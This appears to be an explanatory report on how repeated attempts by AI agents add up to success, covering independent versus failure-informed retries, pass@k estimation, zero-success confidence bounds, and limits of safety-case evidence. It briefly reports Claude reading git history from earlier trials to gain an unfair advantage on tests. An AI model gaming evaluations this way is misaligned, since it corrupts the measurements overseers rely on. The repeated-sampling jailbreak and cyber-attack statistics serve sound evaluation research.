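# Repeated attempts by AI agents: learning from failure compared with independent retries

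## What counts as a retry, and what carries over

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it run commands, edit files, open web pages, read the results and choose its next step. The model's output varies from run to run, so the same agent may fail at a task on one run and succeed on another. People who test agents therefore run them several times on each task, and people who use agents try again when the first result disappoints them. The chance of eventual success depends on the number of runs and on what, if anything, carries over from earlier runs to later ones.

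A company might lock a test server and give an agent twenty tries at getting in. A results table could list "twenty tries" for two different setups. In the first, the company restores the server and deletes the agent's working files after each try, and the next try starts from the original instructions with no hint of an earlier one. In the second, the company restores the server but lets the agent keep a folder of its scripts and its notes on what it tried and how the server responded, so by the twentieth try it can consult its records of nineteen failures.

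In this report, an *attempt* is one complete try at a task, from a defined starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or uses up its budget (a cap on time, money or number of actions). *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a test harness for agents that repeat computer tasks, uses the same boundaries and does not count the model calls and actions inside a trial as further attempts. An agent that enters forty wrong passwords before its time runs out has therefore made one attempt.

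A *session* is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, the agent's working context (the text the model can see while it works) disappears unless the agent or its operator saves something. Attempts and sessions usually coincide, but a long attempt can span several sessions linked by a file of notes, and a single session can contain several attempts. For example, *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) let agents solving visual puzzles on a screen restart a puzzle after a dead end, and either cleared the history from before the restart or left it in view.

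There is no standard vocabulary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a "trial" and the check on success a "grader". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses "session" for the stored log of events, which remains after any single run ends.

A *reset* returns the environment to its starting state. Both versions of the server test reset the server, but only the wiped version also resets the agent. Some targets do not allow a reset. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a login page that locks an account after several failures, so each attempt changes the conditions of the next.

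A *verifier* is a check that tells the agent or its operator whether an attempt succeeded. On the test server, it could be a secret file that only someone inside can read. Without a verifier, nobody knows whether to try again, and a faulty one distorts every success rate based on it. The *scaffold* is the set of prompts, tools and program around a model that makes it an agent, and it can matter as much as the model does. Anthropic describes a case in which problems with both lowered the score of its model Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. The model first scored 42%. A researcher then found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". After the researcher fixed the bugs and switched to a less constrained scaffold, the model scored 95%. The figures do not show how much of the increase came from the scaffold.

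The *per-attempt success rate*, written *p*, is the probability that a single fresh attempt succeeds. It applies to one model in one scaffold, on one task, with one budget. Testers estimate it from the share of attempts that succeed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in May 2026 that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If those attempts all started fresh under the same conditions, the natural estimate of *p* is 60%, but with only ten attempts, a standard 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

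Much of the evidence on security comes from capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver gets a description and some starting files and has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The flag serves as the verifier, because producing it shows that the solver solved the task.

### Independent attempts

Attempts are *independent* when the same agent makes each one from the same starting state and nothing learned in one reaches another. Wei and colleagues describe this as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent acts, reads the result and adds both to its memory. The outer loop starts each new attempt by emptying that memory.

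An agent counts as the same across attempts only if its budget and machine stay the same, as well as its model. In Anthropic's internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. That difference is enough to make a comparison between two sets of attempts unreliable if they were run on different machines.

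If the conditions hold, the chance of success on a given task is *p* on every attempt, including a twentieth attempt that follows nineteen failures. An observer who does not know *p* should lower their estimate of it as failures mount, because a run of failures suggests a hard task, but the failures do not change *p* itself. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) therefore states the condition as independence *conditional on the task*. Across a batch of tasks, a failure does carry information, since the tasks still unsolved after one round tend to be the harder ones.

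Independent attempts can also differ from one another because the model's output varies. An agent whose memory is wiped between attempts can take a different route into the server each time, and plain repetition helps only because of this variation.

Resetting everything between attempts does not guarantee that they are independent. Huang points out that a reset determines what the agent receives at the start of an attempt, but it is still an assumption that *p* stays constant afterwards and that one outcome doesn't affect another. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history (the saved record of changes to the code) left by earlier trials, so trials that were meant to be independent were not. Shared faults can instead make attempts fail together. If the test machine is short of memory, for example, twenty attempts may all fail for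 that one reason, which is much weaker evidence about the agent than twenty independent failures would be.

### What a failure-informed retry carries

A *failure-informed retry* is a new attempt on the same task that uses a record of earlier failures. Experiments differ in which form of record they allow.

Notes are the most common. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, took failed attempts at fixing real software bugs and ran each again from the original files under several conditions. One retry received nothing beyond the first prompt. Others received:

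- a shortened transcript of the failed attempt
- a "lesson" that the same model wrote from that transcript
- an automatic digest of the failing tests, the error messages and the files the agent had changed
- the lesson and the digest together.

In a follow-up, the researchers added a condition in which they told the agent only that an earlier attempt had failed and that the workspace was back in its original state. This is a useful control, but the attempts are no longer strictly independent, because an agent that knows the obvious fix did not work may look for a less obvious one.

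Code can carry over separately from notes. Ye and colleagues restored the original files every time, so the failed repairs did not carry over, even if the notes described them. The agent with the folder on the test server keeps its scripts, although the server returns to its starting state. If a script from the fourth attempt did half the job, the agent can begin the fifth by running it and use its budget for the other half.

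The scaffold can change too. In one procedure that Wei and colleagues tested, the model read its latest failed run and its earlier revisions of the prompt, then wrote a new addition to the instructions for the next attempt. An operator could also add a tool or raise the time limit. Raising the time limit makes any comparison harder to interpret, since a retry with more time might have succeeded without any record of failure.

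A record of earlier failures does not necessarily help the agent. A failed attempt seldom shows what the right approach would have been, and Bai and colleagues note that an incomplete account of a failure can keep the agent on a wrong approach that a fresh attempt would have abandoned by chance. Experiments therefore need a *memory-free control*, a comparison arm with the same number of attempts or the same budget but no record of earlier failures. Without this control, a rise in success over twenty attempts could be due entirely to the number of attempts. In VRL-Bench, all conditions share the same first attempt on each task and differ only after it fails.

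The agent, its operator, or both may do the learning. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh context window and gets knowledge from two kinds of file: instructions that the user writes, and notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. In the server test, a person might read the nineteen transcripts, see that the agent keeps overlooking one part of the server, and mention it in the next prompt. If the agent then succeeds, both it and the person contributed. Wei and colleagues excluded such help from their experiments to measure what the model could add by itself, but they acknowledge that real adversaries can study where the agent fails and revise the prompt by hand.

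### Longer runs, practice and retraining

A longer single session can resemble a failure-informed retry, because the agent sees its mistakes in both. But a retry starts fresh, discarding most of the earlier attempt and carrying over a selection. An agent that continues keeps its whole context, including any mistaken assumptions, and the changes it has made to the target. When Wei and colleagues let their agent take more steps within one attempt, its results improved, but it often got stuck issuing the same command repeatedly. Long runs can also fill the context window.

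Memory does matter within an attempt, as a simulation in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) illustrates. The task was a chain of operations, each needing a valid code, and a run failed once the number of wrong codes exceeded a set limit. One program guessed at random every time. Another also guessed, but crossed off codes that had already failed for the current operation. With eight errors allowed, random guessing completed 1.27% of tasks and elimination completed 6.54%. With 56 allowed, random guessing completed 78.56% and elimination completed every task, as it had to, because it had enough errors to rule out all the wrong codes. The second program's advantage came from remembering failures rather than from better reasoning. The size of the gap does not transfer to most real tasks, because few offer a short list of options to cross off.

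Practice on other tasks gives an agent more general lessons than failures on the current task do. From practice, it might learn to check a server's configuration early, but only a failure on *this* server can show that a particular way in is closed. General lessons may also be wrong for the current task. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which compares agents that persist across research tasks with agents that start each task afresh, reports that some persistent agents applied an earlier lesson too broadly and narrowed their search around assumptions that did not hold. Researchers often call both kinds of learning "memory", and the same software can serve both. Bai and colleagues adapted two memory methods, originally tested across different queries or tasks, to learn only from failures on the current case, and emptied the memory between cases.

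The line between a retry and a new task is not always clear. In one of the two benchmarks in VRL-Bench, each new trial presents a different instance of the same type of task, so a lesson about the procedure carries over, but a remembered answer may not.

Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to any input. Wei and colleagues also tried this, training the model further on 33 successful runs they had collected on a set of practice tasks. New weights give the model a new *p*, potentially on every task. A failure-informed retry leaves the weights unchanged, so unlike retraining, it can be undone by deleting the folder, which puts the agent on the test server back where it was before its first attempt.

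### Why the kind of attempt matters for safety claims

An *inability argument* holds that a system is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) applies this claim to "any realistic deployment setting", and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for making such an argument about cyberattacks. The evidence is mostly a set of test tasks that the system fails. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes the central step as running each task and translating the result into a probability that the model can solve it. This translation depends on the number and kind of attempts the testers ran. Twenty failures by an agent that is wiped between attempts are less direct evidence about an agent that keeps a folder between attempts, or one whose operator reads the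 transcripts. A related premise of the argument in *Safety Cases* is that the systems will stay incapable of the test tasks even as they learn or are modified in use.

Testers have mostly measured fresh attempts. Wei and colleagues listed seven earlier evaluations of cyber capability, including ones by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American AI safety institutes. Five used repeated attempts, up to 30 in one case, and none rewrote the prompt after a failure. But a person who badly wants the agent to succeed has no reason to discard the work from a failed attempt, so it is unclear how well a success rate measured on fresh attempts predicts what a persistent user will achieve.

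## Cumulative success when attempts are independent

Before asking what a record of failures adds, one needs to know how far an agent gets by simply trying again. For independent attempts the calculation is short. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* fails with probability 1 − *p*. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so:

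cumulative success after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. Multiplying 1% by 100 gives the average number of successes, which is one, but some batches of 100 contain two or three successes and others contain none. The same agent needs 69 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success and 299 for a 95% chance. For any small *p*, about 1/*p* attempts give a 63% chance, so an agent with a *p* of 0.1% needs about 1,000.

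Each further attempt adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. If *p* is 1%, the first attempt adds one percentage point to cumulative success and the hundredth adds 0.37. The curve therefore flattens even though the task and the agent stay the same.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

Testers do not know *p*. They could run *k* attempts on each task and count the tasks that the agent solved at least once, but that figure can vary a lot from one experiment to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used a steadier method to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They gave it HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, with automatic tests of the code as the verifier. For each problem they drew 200 samples, meaning 200 separate answers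 from the model, and used all of them to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100. Their estimator is:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]

Here *n* is the number of attempts the testers ran on a task, *c* is the number that succeeded, and *k* is the number of attempts the estimate covers, which cannot exceed *n*. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* − *c* failures. The fraction is therefore the share of batches of *k* attempts that contain only failures.

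For example, if an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 runs on a task, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of those contain only failures. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%. If the agent fails all ten runs on a second task, its pass@3 on that task is estimated as zero, and the average across the two tasks is 27%.

Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate straight into the first formula, instead of using the counting method, gives estimates that are too low on average. With the observed rate of 2 in 10, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. The gap doesn't fully close even when *n* is more than five times *k*. It arises because cumulative success rises steeply at low values of *p* and then levels off, so an estimate of *p* that is too low by chance lowers the result more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it.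 The counting method avoids this bias because a batch of *k* runs picked without regard to their results is equivalent to *k* independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At *k* = 1, the estimator is the average of the success rates, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes in an analysis of 500 tasks with ten runs each. It can't be used when *k* is larger than *n*, the number of attempts per task. Wei and colleagues ran 12 attempts per security task and plotted pass@k up to *k* = 10, and the gains slowed as *k* increased. A tester would have to extrapolate from data like these to estimate success over 100 attempts.

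### Why an average success rate misleads

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* applies to one task at a time. A whole benchmark's pass@1 is an average over tasks, so using it as *p* does not generally give the benchmark's success rate after *k* attempts.

Two pools of tasks can both have an average success rate of 10%. In the first, *p* is 10% on every task, and ten attempts solve 65% of them. In the second, the agent always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, so any number of attempts solves 10% of them. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, putting the average success rate into the formula overstates cumulative success. The curve's shape again causes the error, but this time in the opposite direction. Extra success probability on an easy task adds little, because repeated attempts would have solved that task anyway.

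Real agents can come close to the second pool. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran one agent 16 times on each task in a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Its pass@1 was 14.5%, so the formula predicts about 92% at 16 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.3%. Both figures come from the same runs, so dividing 14.5 by 20.3 gives the agent's average success rate on the tasks it solved at least once, about 71%. It never solved the other four-fifths of the tasks, so the extra attempts mostly repeated what one attempt could already do.

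With Codex the gap was smaller but still large. Its pass@1 was 28.8%, so the formula predicts almost 100% at 100 samples, where Chen and colleagues measured 70.2%. At ten samples the formula predicts 97%, while *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 46.81%. Three HumanEval problems that Chen and colleagues used as illustrations show how this happens. Codex's success rates on them were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Applying the formula to their average, about 36%, gives 99% after ten samples. Applying it to each problem separately gives nearly 100%, 84% and 5%, which average 63%.

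Two agents with similar averages can therefore gain very different amounts from repetition. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark on repairing security weaknesses in software, gave each agent four attempts at each of 250 tasks:

| Agent | Passed all four attempts | Passed some attempts | Passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 tasks | 44 tasks | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 132 tasks | 66 tasks | 79.2% |
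| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92 tasks | 92 tasks | 73.6% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were within three points of each other at pass@1. Opus gained more from repeated attempts because there were more tasks that it solved on some attempts and failed on others, and only on such tasks can a retry succeed after a first failure. DeepSeek scored 6.6 points below Astra at pass@1 but slightly above it after four attempts.

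The ranking of models can reverse when they must succeed on every attempt rather than at least once. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, a Gemini model and a Claude Opus model each made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one configuration, Gemini completed 76% of the tasks at least once and Opus 68%, but Opus completed 24% on all eight attempts and Gemini completed none. A bank would care about success on every attempt, while a single success is more relevant to an attacker who needs to get in only once.

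An operator can also switch agents. On *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 198 tasks at least once, while Opus and two other leading agents together passed 226. The three agents had twelve attempts between them, which is more than Opus had alone. But Opus passed 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and Astra passed 17 that Opus never did. One agent may pass a task that another repeatedly fails, and a formula with a single *p* doesn't account for this.

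### When success keeps climbing

Suppose the nine impossible tasks in the second pool instead had a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, and the agent still always solved the tenth. After ten attempts at each task, it would have solved about 11% of the tasks on average, compared with 10% in the original pool. After 1,000 attempts, it would have solved 67%, while the original pool would still be at 10%. If a tester ran only ten attempts on each of the ten tasks in the new pool, there would be a 91% chance that the agent solved none of the nine hard ones, and the results would then look exactly like those from the original pool.

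In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of slow climb by drawing up to 10,000 samples per problem from models of the time. On competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems. An agent built on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software issues in one attempt and 56% in 250 independent attempts. These gains are large but well short of what the average single-attempt success rates would suggest. For Gemma-2B, the formula predicts about 86% at 10,000 samples.

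Cumulative success does not always rise with more attempts. None of the eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tried on the programming problems solved any of them, even with 10,000 samples per problem. The researchers suspected that the models had seen too little code in training. Even when more samples produce more correct answers, those answers can be hard to identify. On mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and to 98.44% with 10,000. When the researchers chose a final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A capture-the-flag task avoids this difficulty because the flag can be checked reliably.

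Many of the curves followed a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the share of problems solved is proportional to *k*^−*b* for some positive constant *b*. When most problems are solved, that logarithm is close to the share still unsolved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the power law puzzling because the chance of still having no success on a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Each halving of that chance takes the same number of extra attempts, whereas under a power law, each halving of the unsolved share requires multiplying the number of attempts by the same factor.

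They attribute this to how success rates vary across problems. After *k* attempts, most problems with *p* well above 1/*k* are solved and most with *p* well below it are not, so the unsolved share depends on how many problems have success rates below roughly 1/*k*. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected unsolved share is 1/(*k* + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If more problems have success rates near zero, the unsolved share falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent *b* appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*^(*b* − 1). With *b* = 0.5, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts.

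They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had repeatedly tried to get models to answer. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the theory requires. The theory also explained why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an overall success curve that rose faster than a power law. The model had answered every harmful request within the sampling budget, so no tail of very hard cases remained.

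The size of the tail depends partly on how an operator runs the model. Chen and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's outputs more varied as it increases. For one of their smaller models, 0.2 was best for a single sample and 0.8 was best for 100. A higher temperature can raise the chance of an occasional success on hard problems while making the model less reliable on easy ones. A pass@1 score from a test tuned for single attempts may therefore be a poor basis for predicting success over a hundred attempts.

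### Forecasting rare successes

If the tail determines success over many attempts, a forecast has to estimate the tail. A common approach has been to fit a power law to pass@k at small *k* and extend it to larger *k*. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) list several faults in this approach in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points on the curve all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also have a different slope at small *k* than at large *k*. In their tests, the fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

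Their alternative assumes that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and chooses the curve that makes the observed number of successes on each task most likely. It then averages 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over that distribution. The method also runs more of its samples on the hardest tasks, because another run on an easy task adds little information about the tail of low success rates. Its forecasts were closer than those of the earlier methods on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 samples per task as the reference.

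But the method assumes that every success rate is strictly between 0 and 1, so every task is eventually solved given enough attempts. The pool with nine impossible tasks breaks this assumption, and a tester can't tell from a modest number of runs which kind of pool they have. Kazdan and colleagues note that even with unlimited data, the forecast may converge to the wrong value if a beta distribution doesn't fit the benchmark. They also exclude retries that use feedback from earlier attempts.

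In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the related question of whether a behaviour that never appeared in a small test will appear once a model has answered many thousands of queries. Each query has its own probability *p*ᵢ of producing the behaviour, so the chance of seeing it at least once is one minus the product of the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ). If every *p*ᵢ equals *p*, this becomes the familiar 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* queries. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers took the ten highest probabilities in a test set and extrapolated from them to larger sets.

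Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, which is a wide margin, and 34% were too low. Jones and colleagues also assumed that adversaries do not adapt to what they see.

For most of their experiments, they could calculate from the model itself how likely it was to produce a particular text, so they could measure probabilities far too small to show up in a few runs. Testers of agents generally can't do this, because an agent's attempt to get into a server, for example, depends on how the server responds at each step. Testers usually have to run the attempt and count the successes, and for a dangerous task the count is often zero.

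### What zero successes prove

After ten failures in ten attempts, the observed success rate and every pass@k estimate up to *k* = 10 are zero, though the true *p* may still be above zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the usual standard error is also zero, which makes the estimate look certain.

A better answer is a confidence bound, the highest *p* at which ten straight failures would have at least a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 26%. For 16 straight failures, the bound is about 17%. These are one-sided 95% bounds, which suit the question of how high *p* could be. For larger numbers of attempts *n*, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

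The bound is not an estimate of *p*, because ten failures do little to distinguish a success rate of 1% from a rate of zero. An agent with a 1% success rate has a 90% chance of failing all ten attempts, and an agent that can never succeed is certain to fail them all.

A bound on *p* can be carried forward to a larger number of attempts by putting it into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For 0 successes in 16, a *p* of 17% over 100 attempts gives cumulative success above 99.99%. The test has therefore ruled out practically nothing about what would happen over 100 attempts at that task. More failures bring the bound down slowly:

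| Result on one task | Upper bound on *p* | Upper bound on cumulative success over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% | above 99.99% |
| 0 of 16 | 17% | above 99.99% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 0 of 10,000 | 0.030% | 3.0% |

If all of a tester's attempts fail, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in the same number of further attempts is 95%, however many attempts the tester made. To bring the bound for 100 further attempts below 10%, the tester would need 2,844 failures in a row. That is feasible for short programming problems but expensive when each attempt takes an agent hours on a simulated network.

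*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) generalizes this. For any cap on the number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety. If *p* is 0.01%, for instance, 100 attempts produce no harm 99% of the time, almost as often as if *p* were zero.

Pooling failures from several tasks lowers the upper bound on their *average* success rate, but not the bound for any single task. With 20 tasks and ten failures on each, a tester has 200 failures, and the upper bound on the average is about 1.5%. One task could still have a success rate of 26% if the other nineteen were at zero. The bound for a single task matters more if success at any one of the tasks would be dangerous.

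Developers' published results often make even this calculation difficult. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how several companies report results at or near zero. An OpenAI figure counts repeated runs of one task. An Anthropic figure counts tasks, each with 30 attempts, and a Google report on Gemini allows between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task's complexity. A reader who treats all these counts as numbers of independent attempts will get the wrong bound. If a developer reports 0% without a total, there may still have been some successes, because the figure may be rounded.

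Even a correct count supports a bound only if the attempts meet the conditions for independence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives such bounds for tasks with several steps. It warns that the bounds rest on assumptions that a test of the agent does not check, and that changing those assumptions can substantially change the number of attempts a bound allows. The table assumes a constant *p*, so its bounds may not hold for an agent that keeps notes on its failures.

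## Cumulative success when each failure informs the next attempt

An agent that keeps notes on its failures may be more or less likely to succeed on its fifth attempt than on its first, so the calculation requires a separate probability for each attempt instead of a single *p*. The *conditional success rate*, written *p*ₜ, is the probability that attempt *t* succeeds, given that all earlier attempts failed. The first attempt has no earlier attempts, so *p*₁ is the ordinary *p*.

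To fail *k* times in a row, an agent has to fail the first attempt, then fail the second after that failure, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of these failures gives the chance that all *k* attempts fail, so:

cumulative success after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ)

If an agent has a 10% chance of success on its first attempt, 15% on its second after one failure, and 20% on its third after two, its cumulative chance of success is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or about 39%. Three independent attempts at 10% each give about 27%.

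The formula holds for any series of attempts, whether or not the agent learns, and it reduces to the formula for independent attempts when every *p*ₜ on a task is the same. The rates are hard to estimate. Fresh attempts measure only *p*₁, however many a tester runs. A single series yields at most one observation of each *p*ₜ, so to estimate *p*₅ the tester has to run many separate series, each with its own notes, and look at the fifth attempt in those whose first four attempts failed.

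### Selection and learning

Across a batch of tasks, *p*ₜ can fall even though the agent doesn't change. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, and its memory is wiped after each attempt. On the first attempt it solves 25% of the tasks. One-third of the remaining tasks are solvable, so *p*₂ is 17%. By the third attempt only one in five of the remaining tasks is solvable, so *p*₃ is 10%. This decline comes from *selection*, in which the agent solves the easier tasks first and drops them, leaving a harder set for later attempts.

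Learning pushes the other way. Suppose the same agent keeps notes, and after one failure they raise its chance on the solvable tasks from 50% to 70%:

| Attempt | *p*ₜ without notes | Cumulative success | *p*ₜ with notes | Cumulative success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 37.5% | 23.3% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 43.8% | 9.1% | 47.8% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 46.9% | 3.0% | 49.3% |

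The notes help on every solvable task, yet *p*ₜ still falls at each step, so a falling *p*ₜ doesn't show that the agent learned nothing. From the third attempt on, *p*ₜ is even lower with notes than without them, because the agent with notes has already solved more of the solvable tasks. The conditional rates are comparable only at the second attempt, when both versions of the agent still face the same set of tasks. After that, the fair comparison is between the columns of cumulative success, which is why an experiment needs a memory-free control with the same number of attempts.

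The same pattern appears in real data. Bai and colleagues gave an agent up to six attempts at each of 134 tasks in AlfWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. It solved 76 tasks on a first attempt that both conditions shared. From there it either carried forward written reflections on its failures or started with no memory. Their cumulative figures imply these conditional rates:

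| Attempt | *p*ₜ without reflections | *p*ₜ with reflections |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 28% |
| 3 | 8% | 24% |
| 4 | 11% | 0% |
| 5 | 3% | 0% |
| 6 | 11% | 0% |

The agent with reflections finished slightly ahead, solving 76.1% of tasks against 74.6%, although it solved nothing after its third attempt. Selection partly explains the lack of later successes, since the agent had only 32 tasks left by then and the memory-free agent had 44. But selection can't easily explain all of it, because the memory-free agent solved 13 of those 32 tasks within its six attempts. The reflections may have kept the agent away from approaches that would have worked, though with so few tasks some of the difference could be luck.

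The opposite mistake is to credit learning whenever results improve over time. *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark on which agents work for at least 12 hours on each task, plots an agent's best score so far. That score can never fall, and lucky attempts would raise it even if the agent learned nothing. ByteDance's researchers therefore compared one continuous 12-hour run, which scored 43.0, with six fresh two-hour runs, which scored 36.1.

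### How much an agent can learn from a failure

The size of the gain depends on what information a failure provides and whether any of the work survives. Simon (1962) argues more generally in *The Architecture of Complexity* that problem solvers search by trial and error, and that the selectivity of their search always comes from some kind of feedback from the environment. The gains can differ greatly, even in simple models.

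#### Crossing off what has failed

Suppose exactly one of a task's *n* options works, and each attempt tests one option. The agent has no reason to prefer any option, and a failure shows only that the option it tried is wrong. An agent that never repeats a failed option succeeds within *k* attempts with probability *k*/*n*. An agent that forgets its failures may pick the same wrong option again, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*.

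With 100 options, the agent with the list has a 10% chance of having succeeded after ten attempts, and the agent without it has a 9.6% chance. The difference is small because an agent that has tried so few options seldom repeats one. After 50 attempts the chances are 50% and 39%, and after 100 they are 100% and 63%. The gain is largest at this point, when *k* equals *n*, and the ratio of the two chances never exceeds 1.58, even for very large *n*.

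The same kind of memory produced a larger gain in the simulation in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* because the program had to find a whole chain of codes under a single limit on total errors, and the errors it avoided on each code added up.

The limit of 1.58 also depends on the forgetful agent guessing evenly, but a language model often favours one approach. Suppose there are ten options and the forgetful agent picks one particular wrong option 90% of the time, choosing evenly among the other nine otherwise. Its *p* is 1.1%, and ten fresh attempts give it an 11% chance of success. An agent that never repeats a failed option is certain to succeed within ten attempts.

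In AlfWorld attempts where the harness showed or hid the agent's reflections at random, Bai and colleagues estimated that the agent repeated the complete action sequence of an earlier failed attempt 38% of the time when it could not see the reflections and 11% of the time when it could. Across all their AlfWorld conditions, none of the 304 exact repeats succeeded, compared with 137 (about 20%) of the 704 later attempts that changed something.

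#### Feedback on the parts

A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If a wrong combination only fails to open the lock, an agent that records every combination it has tried may need all 10,000 tries, and about 5,000 on average. If each dial shows when it is on the right digit, the agent can set one dial at a time and needs at most 40 tries. If it turns all the unsolved dials on every try, it needs at most ten. An agent that forgets which dials were right and guesses at random each time would open the lock within 40 tries about 0.4% of the time.

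Simon uses a larger version, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A blind search would take about 50 billion billion tries on average. If a faulty mechanism clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the average falls to about 500.

Coarser feedback also helps a great deal. If the four-dial lock shows only when the first pair of dials is right and when the second pair is right, the agent needs at most 200 tries. The feedback splits one large search into several smaller ones, so the numbers of tries add instead of multiplying.

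The model assumes that the signals are accurate and that the right digit on one dial does not depend on the others. Real tasks vary in how well they fit these assumptions. A list of failed software tests is something like a dial that shows when it is right, though fixing one failure may cause another. A server that returns the same refusal whatever the mistake is closer to the blind lock. Even when two tasks have the same *p* on a fresh attempt, one in 10,000 here, a persistent agent can solve one far faster than the other.

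#### Keeping finished work

Suppose a task has five stages, the agent has a 30% chance of passing each, and an attempt ends when a stage fails. A fresh attempt has to pass all five, so its chance of success, *p*, is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If every attempt starts over, 20 attempts give about a 5% chance of at least one success.

Now suppose the agent keeps each stage it finishes and starts the next attempt at the first unfinished one. It has an 89% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, which is the chance of passing five stages before failing 20 times. Its chance of passing any stage is still 30%, so *p*ₜ rises only because less of the task is left, from 0.24% on the first attempt to about 11% on the tenth and 18% on the twentieth. If each attempt had time for only one stage, the chance of finishing within 20 attempts would be 76%.

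A test on fresh attempts would barely detect this agent's potential, because a tester who ran 100 of them would have a 78% chance of seeing no successes.

The model assumes that a finished stage stays finished and that the stages have separate chances of success. If the operator resets the environment each time, it also assumes that the agent's saved scripts repeat the finished stages reliably, using few resources.

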